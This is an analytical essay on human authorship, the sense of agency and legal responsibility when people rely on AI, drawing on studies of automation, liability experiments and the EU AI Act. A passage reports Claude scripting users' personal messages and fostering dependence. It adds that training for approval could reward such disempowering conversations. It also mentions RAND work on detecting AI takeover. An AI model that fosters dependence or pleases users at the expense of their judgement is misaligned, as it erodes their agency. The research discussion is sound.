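Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated people who lose ability as they depend on AI. The simulation can't show that real people do so, because the researchers set the rate of loss themselves. They also propose a measure that could be used on real people, based on regular tests without AI:

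drift = (later unaided performance − earlier unaided performance) ÷ time between the tests.

A negative value means unaided performance is falling. In the Polish study, the midpoints of the two periods were about three months apart, so the drift was about −2 percentage points a month. At that rate, the doctors would have found no adenomas at all within another year. The fall therefore looks more like a single change in habits or circumstances than the start of a steady decline, and two measurements are too few to reveal a self-reinforcing loop.

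## Keeping the final say while losing authorship

A person who has lost the skill to check a system may still have the right to overrule it. Whether that person is "in control" depends on which of four things the phrase means.

Formal power is the right to decide, granted by a law, a contract or a job description. A person has causal power if choosing differently would have changed the outcome. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects. Authorship is the degree to which a decision's options, reasons and final choice come from the person's own judgement.

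People often have one kind of control but lack another. Someone who presses a disconnected lift button just before the doors close may feel that they closed them. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can also fail to feel in control of something they largely caused. A diner who always orders whatever a friend orders has the right to choose, changes what the kitchen cooks, and feels that the choice is their own, but the reasons for it are the friend's.

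### An official and a ranked list

Suppose a council has money for ten emergency housing grants and receives 400 applications. An AI system scores them all and shows an official the 20 with the highest scores, with the top ten already ticked. The official reads the list, approves it and signs. Authorship could have passed to the system at any of four steps.

| Step | What the system supplies | What an official who kept authorship would do |
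|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | "Need" means the risk of losing one's home within six months | Ask whether need should mean something else |
| Choosing the options | 20 names out of 400 | Look at some of the other 380 |
| Weighing reasons | 70 per cent for risk, 30 per cent for time spent waiting | Decide how much each reason should count |
| Choosing | Ten names already ticked | Choose before seeing the ticks |

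The official can pick ten names from the list of 20 in 184,756 ways, but can't pick any of the other 380 applicants. The choice may still feel wide. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more alternatives to choose from. A list of 20 names might therefore make the official feel more in control than a list of 12, even though the official drew up neither list.

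The weights can matter as much as the options. Suppose one applicant scores 9 out of 10 for risk and 2 for waiting, while another scores 5 and 8. With weights of 70 and 30 per cent, the first totals 6.9 and the second 5.9. With equal weights, the totals are 5.5 and 6.5, and the order reverses. An official who sees only the ranking can't tell that the order depends on a judgement about how much waiting should count.

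An official who rejects a recommended applicant may still make only part of the decision. If the official unticks the third of ten recommended applicants for a grant and the eleventh moves up automatically, the official has decided who loses the grant but not who gets it instead.

A person can also keep authorship of one step in a decision and lose it at another. The radiology residents who classified a case correctly and then changed the treatment plan to fit the AI's estimate had made the diagnosis themselves, but not the plan.

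Losing authorship is not always bad for the applicants. If elected councillors debated the weights and voted for them, an official who follows the list closely is carrying out their decision and is less able to favour friends. But if a developer chose the weights because they matched past decisions, nobody may ever have judged whether they were fair.

An experimenter could measure how much authorship the official has kept by preparing two defensible lists, one for each set of weights, and giving each to a different group of officials. If both groups approve whichever ten names are at the top, the ranking determines the outcome. Unlike a test with planted errors, this one gives officials no wrong list to catch. An official could pass every test for over-reliance and still have no influence on which names are chosen.

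### Whether the official would notice

In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) separates the experience of making a decision from those of moving one's body and causing an outcome. Most experiments have studied the last two, but a chatbot can influence a person earlier, while they are still thinking, by making some options stand out and framing the trade-offs. Kong predicts that strong AI suggestions will weaken people's feeling that a decision began with them, but not their feeling that they caused its result. Kong proposes this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

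If Kong is right, the official would sense that something was missing. Stage magic gives a reason to doubt this. In a technique called forcing, a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator believes the choice is free. In the theoretical paper *Forced Yet Free*, Toida (2026) cites experiments in which several such techniques left spectators' sense of free choice intact. The feeling of having chosen is therefore poor evidence of authorship. But a spectator seldom has a reason to prefer one card to another, so the magician has little judgement to displace. An official who knows one of the families on the list would be harder to steer without their noticing.

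### Measuring the feeling of control

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much they felt they caused something. Their answers may reflect what they know about the situation rather than what they felt, so psychologists also measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the time between an act and its effect as shorter than it is.

In the original method, which *Beyond the "urge to move"* describes, people watch a fast-moving clock and report when they pressed a button or when they heard a tone. If the press causes the tone, they tend to place the press later, and the tone earlier, than when each occurs alone. Then

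binding = shift of the press towards the tone + shift of the tone towards the press.

Suppose a tone follows a press by 250 milliseconds. If someone perceives the press 15 milliseconds later than usual and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, binding is 60 milliseconds, and the interval seems to last about 190. Researchers can more quickly ask people to estimate the interval directly, then look for estimates that are too short, or shorter in one condition than in another.

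*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used direct estimates to study automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft blocked the route, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. The researchers handed these steps to the autopilot one by one.

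| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full automation | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later showing whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. With each step the autopilot took over, they judged the same delays to be longer and rated their own part in the manoeuvre lower.

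The full automation condition is hard to compare with the rest because participants had no button to press and timed the delay from a light instead. The other three conditions are more informative because participants ended each with the same button press. The delay after that press seemed longer when the autopilot had chosen the heading. What people did before the final press therefore affected how they experienced its result, as we would expect if the feeling of control depends partly on authorship.

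The effect did not appear at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's time estimates with their ratings, and found an average correlation of −0.84. This is less impressive than it looks, because each correlation is based on four levels of automation, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions as automation increases will correlate strongly, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

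*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments. In the second, 50 participants played a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost points. The participant pressed a key, the computer spoke a direction, and the ghost moved. Participants chose the direction with the arrow keys in one condition, and in the other they pressed the space bar to make the computer pick one at random.

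Participants underestimated the time between their key press and the computer's voice by about 42 milliseconds on average, which is evidence of binding. They did not significantly underestimate the time between the voice and the ghost's movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. However, neither the voice nor the movement was the participant's own act, so the second interval doesn't test binding between an act and its outcome. Participants did not estimate the time from key press to movement, so the experiment can't rule out binding between those two events.

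Binding did not differ significantly whether people chose the direction or pressed the space bar to leave it to chance. But when asked outright whether they had caused the movement, they mostly said yes if they had chosen the direction and no if they had pressed the space bar.

There is less research on AI advice itself. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, screened 434 papers and found 27 on agency and technologies that assist thinking, which included few objective measures. They then analysed brain recordings from 27 people who played a risk-taking card game with and without what they believed was an AI assistant. The recordings differed between the two conditions, but attention or expectations could also explain the difference.

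In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people read about a legal decision made with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a seven-point scale, the average sense of control fell from 5.07 to 3.94 to 3.32, and the feeling of owning the decision fell from 5.66 to 4.70 to 3.88. The scenarios stated how much authority the human had, so participants may simply have repeated what they had read.

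### What binding measures

Many researchers now doubt that intentional binding measures intention. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, cite studies that found binding when people only watched an action. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that comparable binding occurs when nobody intended the action. In a virtual-reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, participants shortened some intervals more after passive movements than after active ones, the opposite of what the original theory predicts.

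A rival explanation is that binding comes from perceiving one event as the cause of another. According to *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, the brain combines uncertain evidence about when two events happened with its belief about whether one caused the other. If it infers that one did, it adjusts the perceived times of both events to fit the delay it expects between them. An involuntary twitch that sets off a tone could then produce binding too.

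Berberian's result still holds under this explanation, but it means something different. Participants may have seen their button press as a smaller part of the cause as the autopilot did more, which concerns causal power rather than will. Either way, designers cannot use click timing to tell whether an official is still the author of a decision.

A strong sense of agency may not make people intervene. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a survey in which drivers accepted responsibility for a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

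### Decisions handed to a chatbot

Laboratory tasks like these leave out the decisions that matter most to people, such as whether to end a relationship. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost authorship in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma, who led the study, and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors were at outside research institutions.

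They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or press them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't believe that. Or the person might value the forest but, short of time, send in a chatbot-drafted comment that doesn't say so.

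A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, not confirmed harm. They compare this potential to the power a doctor has over a patient. The doctor controls both the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness, and so could disempower the patient, though a good doctor does not.

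One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

| | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
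|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements handed over | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions handed over | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Dividing the last column by the one before it would not give a valid rate, because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. The last column probably also misses many cases, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. Potential of at least moderate severity was concentrated in personal matters. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

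The model classified about 1 in 3,900 conversations as showing severe "authority projection", in which users treated Claude as a master, a parent or a divine figure, or asked its permission for everyday decisions. The true rate is probably lower, because the category also included conversations in which users cast themselves as the master and Claude as the servant.

Users lost authorship most clearly when Claude scripted their messages. Some repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send these messages word for word and come back for the next one. Some later expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In its summary of the research, Anthropic wrote that people were "voluntarily ceding" their agency and that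 Claude obliged instead of redirecting them.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that these users would have done better without Claude. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and friends have always helped each other write difficult ones. Anthropic was studying its own product, with its own models as judges, and has an interest in finding that serious problems are rare. But outsiders could not have examined these conversations, and some of the results were uncomfortable for Anthropic.

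In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential to reduce users' authorship received more approval than average. Approval was below average when users had apparently acted on the chatbot's advice, or adopted its value judgements, against their own values. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers used regret as one of the main signs of such cases. Users who appeared to have taken on false beliefs kept giving high ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A developer who trains a chatbot to please its users in the moment could therefore reward the conversations that most reduce their authorship.

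### Whether deferring to good advice is a loss

Sharma and colleagues argue that deference is a problem only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions that conflict with a person's values. A child's deference to a parent, or an adult's to an authority they have chosen, need not have these effects. They take the same view of lost skills. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is disempowered only if that skill was essential for seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

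Deferring to someone else's advice is often sensible. Nobody can work out every decision from the beginning, and a patient who insisted on reasoning through each step of an operation would have less time for decisions that matter more to them. Deferring can also be an exercise of judgement. A patient who compares surgeons, picks one and then follows that surgeon's advice is the author of the decision to trust, even though the patient did not design the treatment.

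The opposing view is that authorship has value even when the advice is good. Two people might be equally right to leave their jobs, but one decides after thinking about what they want from work, and the other leaves because a chatbot told them to. Judged by outcomes, neither has lost anything. But the second person can't explain the decision except by pointing to the chatbot, and won't know whether it still holds if circumstances change. Some acts also lose their point when the person performing them isn't their author. Someone who receives a moving apology may feel cheated on learning that the sender copied it, even if the sender agreed with every word.

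The regret in the Claude conversations cannot settle this disagreement. Many of these messages had ended in rejection or a worse quarrel, so people may have regretted the outcome even though "It wasn't me" sounds like a complaint about lost authorship. People whose scripted messages worked may have felt just as little authorship and been delighted. Researchers would have to ask them whether they minded using words that weren't their own.

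For Sharma and colleagues, the process matters as well as the outcome, at least where values are concerned. They write that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that replaces a user's value judgements with its own, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering that user. Their position is easier to defend with a distinction between means and ends. Someone who knows what they want loses little by letting a system work out how to get it, as a driver does with a satnav, but someone who asks a chatbot what they ought to want has no goal of their own by which to judge the answer.

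The case for deference as a free choice also requires that people know roughly what they are handing over and can take it back. Some users said "I can't think for myself", and they may no longer be able to take it back. The argument also doesn't extend easily to the official with the housing grants. Unlike patients who defer to a surgeon about their own bodies, the official gives up judgement over other people's homes, and the applicants never agreed to that.

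### When groups lose control together

A person who hands over one decision may lose little, but if most people do so, their society could lose the ability to change course. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They count decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle an outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

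In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members who agree can make a decision. If AI systems hold two of the seats, the three humans can still outvote them by agreeing with each other. Replacing one more human with an AI system reverses this, because the two remaining humans then need an AI vote to decide anything, while the three AI systems can decide everything without the humans.

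Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways humans can lose agency: fewer humans take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems control the agenda by shaping which options people see. The end point of this loss is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A small group of humans could also fit that description, so the measure has to include who is in the coalition as well as its size.

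Agenda control is the hardest of the three to notice. If five human councillors vote on the 20 names from the housing system, they hold every vote, and counting coalitions among those 20 would reveal no loss, even though no coalition could give a grant to any of the other 380. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations as one warning sign. A falling rate is ambiguous, because people also override a system less when it improves. The rate also leaves out agenda control, because the councillors cannot override the omission of a name they have never seen.

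## Who is held responsible, and what the law asks of the human overseer

When an automated system does harm, the press and the courts tend to look first at the person who had the formal power to intervene. It is easy to assume that this person also had the knowledge and the time to do so. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares what can follow to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the system's reputation.

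One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

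The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, were in a similar position. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected the readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

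Elish argues that aviation rules make it likely that the pilot will be blamed. In the United States, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Regulators also certify the autopilot separately from the person who uses it. The autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the pilot then can't cope, only the pilot has failed under these rules.

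People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the software, and the technicians could not have seen it. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed right after a dramatic accident, and when they had a warning sign that they can be accused of misreading.

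Her evidence is a close reading of a few famous accidents, so it doesn't show how often blame is misplaced. Some support comes from medicine, where researchers at Johns Hopkins University noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators (cited in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

The human operator may also deserve some of the blame. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief prematurely suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but the operator had been looking away from the road, and an attentive one could have braked. A fair way to divide the blame is to ask what other competent people would have done in the same position. In one of the early cockpit simulations, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down. Blaming any one of them would be pointless,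 because another pilot would have done the same.

### How mock jurors use the AI's opinion

Doctors can also be blamed for disagreeing with a machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test of this by Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown and elsewhere, published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient had died. The researchers varied only what the jurors read about AI.

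| What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the tumour, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, although the radiologist's mistake was the same in every version. The AI's disagreement clearly hurt the radiologist's defence. It is unclear whether an AI system that makes the same mistake protects a doctor, because with fewer than 300 people in each group, the small difference between 56 and 50 per cent could be chance.

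The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans the system calls normal that are actually abnormal. Jurors who learned this rate were much more forgiving of a radiologist who, like the system, had missed the bleed. According to Bettelheim, fewer jurors in general ruled against the physician when they had data on the system's errors. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right until someone tells them otherwise.

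A juror who doesn't know the error rate also judges the doctor on an unrepresentative alarm. In the earlier example of an aneurysm program, 72 per cent of the alarms were false, so a radiologist who dismisses most of them is doing the job properly. But patients sue over the alarms that turned out to be real, so the jury sees a case in which the doctor ignored a correct warning.

Jurors can reasonably be harsher when the doctor had a warning, because the flag shows that the bleed was detectable and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. A colleague's warning would do the same, but none of the five versions included one. The experiment therefore can't show whether jurors punish doctors for ignoring a machine in particular or for ignoring any warning.

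### Why a doctor might follow a flag they don't believe

For a radiologist, following a false alarm and dismissing a real one have very different costs. Suppose a radiologist is nearly certain that a marked spot is harmless, and that one in 5,000 such dismissals leads to a lawsuit with $1 million at stake. Suppose also that a follow-up scan costs the patient or an insurer $500 and the radiologist nothing. If real juries behaved like the mock jurors in the brain-bleed case, the average legal loss from a dismissal would be

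1/5,000 × 0.729 × $1,000,000 = about $146.

The radiologist can avoid this loss by ordering the scan. But avoiding one lawsuit takes 5,000 scans, which cost $2.5 million. Without AI, the average loss would be about $112, and the radiologist would still gain by ordering the scan. Most of the incentive therefore comes from someone else paying for the scan, and the AI's flag makes it somewhat stronger. Insurance and out-of-court settlements complicate the calculation but don't change the direction of the incentive.

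Grayson Baird, who worked on the experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said much the same about marks they doubted. A hospital that counted how often its doctors followed the software would record such agreement as trust, even though the doctor may have thought the software was wrong.

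The way a hospital organises the reading can reduce the legal risk. In a second experiment by the same team, published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered the brain-bleed case again, and the AI had flagged the scan each time. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if they had read the scan once, after the flag. Only 53 per cent did so if the radiologist had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. (Penn State describes jurors as "almost 50%" more likely to side against the single reading, but these figures imply about 40 per cent.)

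Jurors may have been impressed by the second look or by the radiologist's having first read the scan without the AI. Testing a version in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the AI's flag would help show which it was. In the mammography experiment described earlier, reading alone first also reduced missed cancers overall, whereas a hurried second look might satisfy a jury without helping patients. Reading every scan twice also takes time, which hospitals often buy the software to save.

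### When the AI departs from standard care

Legal scholars at first worried that doctors would ignore good AI advice. Malpractice law traditionally compares a doctor's treatment with standard care, so following an AI system's unusual recommendation seems legally risky. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants and added two German groups. German courts rely on judge-appointed medical experts, so the researchers wanted to know how physicians would judge another physician.

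Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The average ratings are easiest to compare when grouped by the treatment the patient received.

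| Treatment given | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, on a scale that ends at 7.)

Among American adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whatever the AI had advised, so the AI's agreement mattered slightly more than standard practice. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.50 points on average, and standard care raised it by 0.22. German lay people gave more weight to standard care (about 0.3 points) than to the AI's agreement (about 0.2).

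A doctor who rejects a standard recommendation goes against both the recommendation and standard care, and both count against the doctor. When the recommendation is non-standard, the doctor can follow only one of the two, and participants rated acceptance and rejection about the same. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but their margin for equivalence was half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. That is larger than the 0.71-point gap between American ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice, which they treat as important. Still, the data show that any advantage for accepting non-standard advice was probably below 0.4 points among the Americans.

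They conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI, and that it gives them a strong incentive to follow standard recommendations. That incentive may be bad for a patient whose case is unusual. If the system recommends the normal dose and the doctor sees a reason to change it, the doctor has to go against both the guidelines and the system.

Every average was above the middle of the scale, so even the least popular decision seemed defensible to many participants. They also judged only one invented case, in which the patient always came to harm. Such an experiment leaves out doctors who reject wrong advice and are proved right, and these doctors seldom appear in court either.

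### The doctors' case and the developers' case

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under the AMA's proposal, hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product should be held responsible for the harm it causes. The policy would also protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

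The AMA's best argument is about errors that a doctor cannot catch. A triage system may misjudge how urgent a case is before the doctor has heard of the patient. Another system may base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check the data behind it. Holding the doctor liable for these errors would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

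Protecting doctors who reject AI advice would also remove the pressure to follow flags they don't believe. But a law that protected doctors equally for following and for rejecting advice could leave them with little legal reason to think about it. Much would also depend on how the law defined using a product "as intended". If the instructions tell the doctor to check each result against the scan, a doctor who never does so would not be protected, and most disputes would be about whether the doctor had really checked.

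When developers dispute liability, they start from the doctor's right to decide. In a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that the doctor can examine the patient, knows things the software doesn't, and chooses the treatment, while the developer has no control over what happens in the clinic.

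However, the clause establishes only who has formal power, not whether the doctor had the information or time to find the error. A developer could write the same sentence into the licence of a product whose results nobody can check. Developers can also see errors from many hospitals, which no single doctor can, and correct the software for all of them at once. A rule that made doctors pay for every error would give developers less reason to do so.

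Device makers also oppose some of the regulation that could uncover these errors. Their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers to do the monitoring, because hospitals often can't see why a system fails. Each group, including the AMA, wants the others to carry more of the risk.

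Contracts can move the cost again after a court has assigned it. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that a framework the AMA published in October splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and opposes certain indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses, so a hospital could end up paying for a vendor's mistake. Kallur writes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA's separate guidance on AI agents would assign accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. That is close to what Elish wants, but it isn't binding, and the four criteria can conflict because a doctor often has the authority while the developer knows the risks.

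Some American states have begun to place duties on institutions. A California law due to take effect in January 2027 will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI (KFF, *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, 2026). Pitts and Hennessy, in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (2026), interpret the state's new laws to mean that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will be responsible for how AI behaves in patient care. Eight states also passed laws in 2026 that limit health insurers' ability to rely solely on AI when they refuse coverage. An insurer might try to comply by having an employee approve each refusal, but the employee may approve refusals without reading them.

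### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the overseer's job for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers, the companies that develop a system or market it as their own, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the system or specify safeguards for the organisation that uses it to put in place.

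The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it safely. The wording on automation bias quoted at the beginning also comes from Article 14 and applies particularly to systems that make recommendations for decisions made by people.

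These requirements concern what the overseer is able to do, which the overseer may still fail to do. The operator in Tempe had a brake pedal and did not use it in time. In Skitka's study, students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives but missed as many events the system failed to announce as the other students did. A provider could write a clear warning about automation bias, give the overseer a stop button, and still sell a system whose errors the overseer would seldom catch.

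Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, if it appears to present a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider. They must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months.

Article 26 of the Act requires overseers to have competence, training and support. The Act sets no standard for their attention or motivation, and no limit on how long a person may watch a screen or how many systems one person may supervise. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* is partly right, then, that the Act "says nothing" about whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the work. "Support" could include enough colleagues and time, but a deployer could also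 read it as just a technical helpline.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Adding a second person to Skitka's crews did not reduce errors, but those students shared the monitoring. Two people who each check the evidence without knowing the other's answer may do better if neither relies on the other to be careful.

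An amendment in 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, no provider has to show a regulator that people can oversee its high-risk system "effectively". Regulators could interpret that word strictly and require providers to test whether overseers catch errors, or they could accept documents such as a manual and a training certificate.

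### Green's objection, and the replies

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, since they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often fail to correct it. He argued that the policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms acceptable. An agency can answer any worry about a system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

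For example, in the table of 100 cases at the beginning, the doctor alone would catch eight of the system's ten errors but caught only three with its advice on the screen. A hospital that knew only the first figure might approve the system, relying on the doctor's oversight. It might reject the same system if it measured the doctor and the system together.

Green would move the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, the agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

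An imperfect check can still be worth having. On average, the neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study resisted the software's false marks, and the doctor in the table catches three errors that the system alone would have let through. This is a good reason to keep a person in many decisions, but it doesn't answer Green's second point. The hospital in the example went wrong because it assumed the check was much better than it was.

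A human overseer may also be there for reasons besides catching errors. Someone whom the state has refused a benefit may want an official to listen, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. This is valuable however few mistakes the official finds, but only if the official helped make the decision, because an official who only passes on a score has little to explain.

A more practical objection is that Green asks more of algorithms than of the people they would replace. Officials who decide alone also make errors, and few agencies have had to prove that their officials decide well. If the evidence takes years to collect, officials would keep deciding applications without the algorithm during that time. A fair test would compare the official alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, and an agency could run it before adopting anything.

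A regulator could obtain such evidence without much difficulty by requiring a provider to plant known errors among ordinary cases and report how many the overseers caught. If they caught 80 of 100, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 71 and 87 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish a working check from a nominal one. The test would have to use realistic workloads and errors like the system's own. It would also have to be repeated, because overseers may be less attentive after a year than in the week of the inspection.

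Keeping people alert may also become expensive. Hallsworth mentions a paper on a "Human-AI contracting paradox", according to which supervision costs more as AI becomes more accurate. For example, suppose a careful check takes effort that a worker values at $1 and always finds any error, and the employer pays only for errors found. Checking is then worthwhile only if the reward per error exceeds $10 when one case in ten contains an error, or $1,000 when one in 1,000 does. The same arithmetic applies to penalties, so the penalty needed to make people check also grows as systems improve. A very large penalty could make a doctor check more carefully, or simply order every scan the system suggests.

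### Lawyers and invented citations

Cases in which lawyers cite court decisions that an AI system made up are an unusually clear test of personal responsibility. Unlike a radiologist, who may be unable to tell whether an AI system's mark on a scan is right, a lawyer can find out for certain whether a decision exists by spending a few minutes in a legal database.

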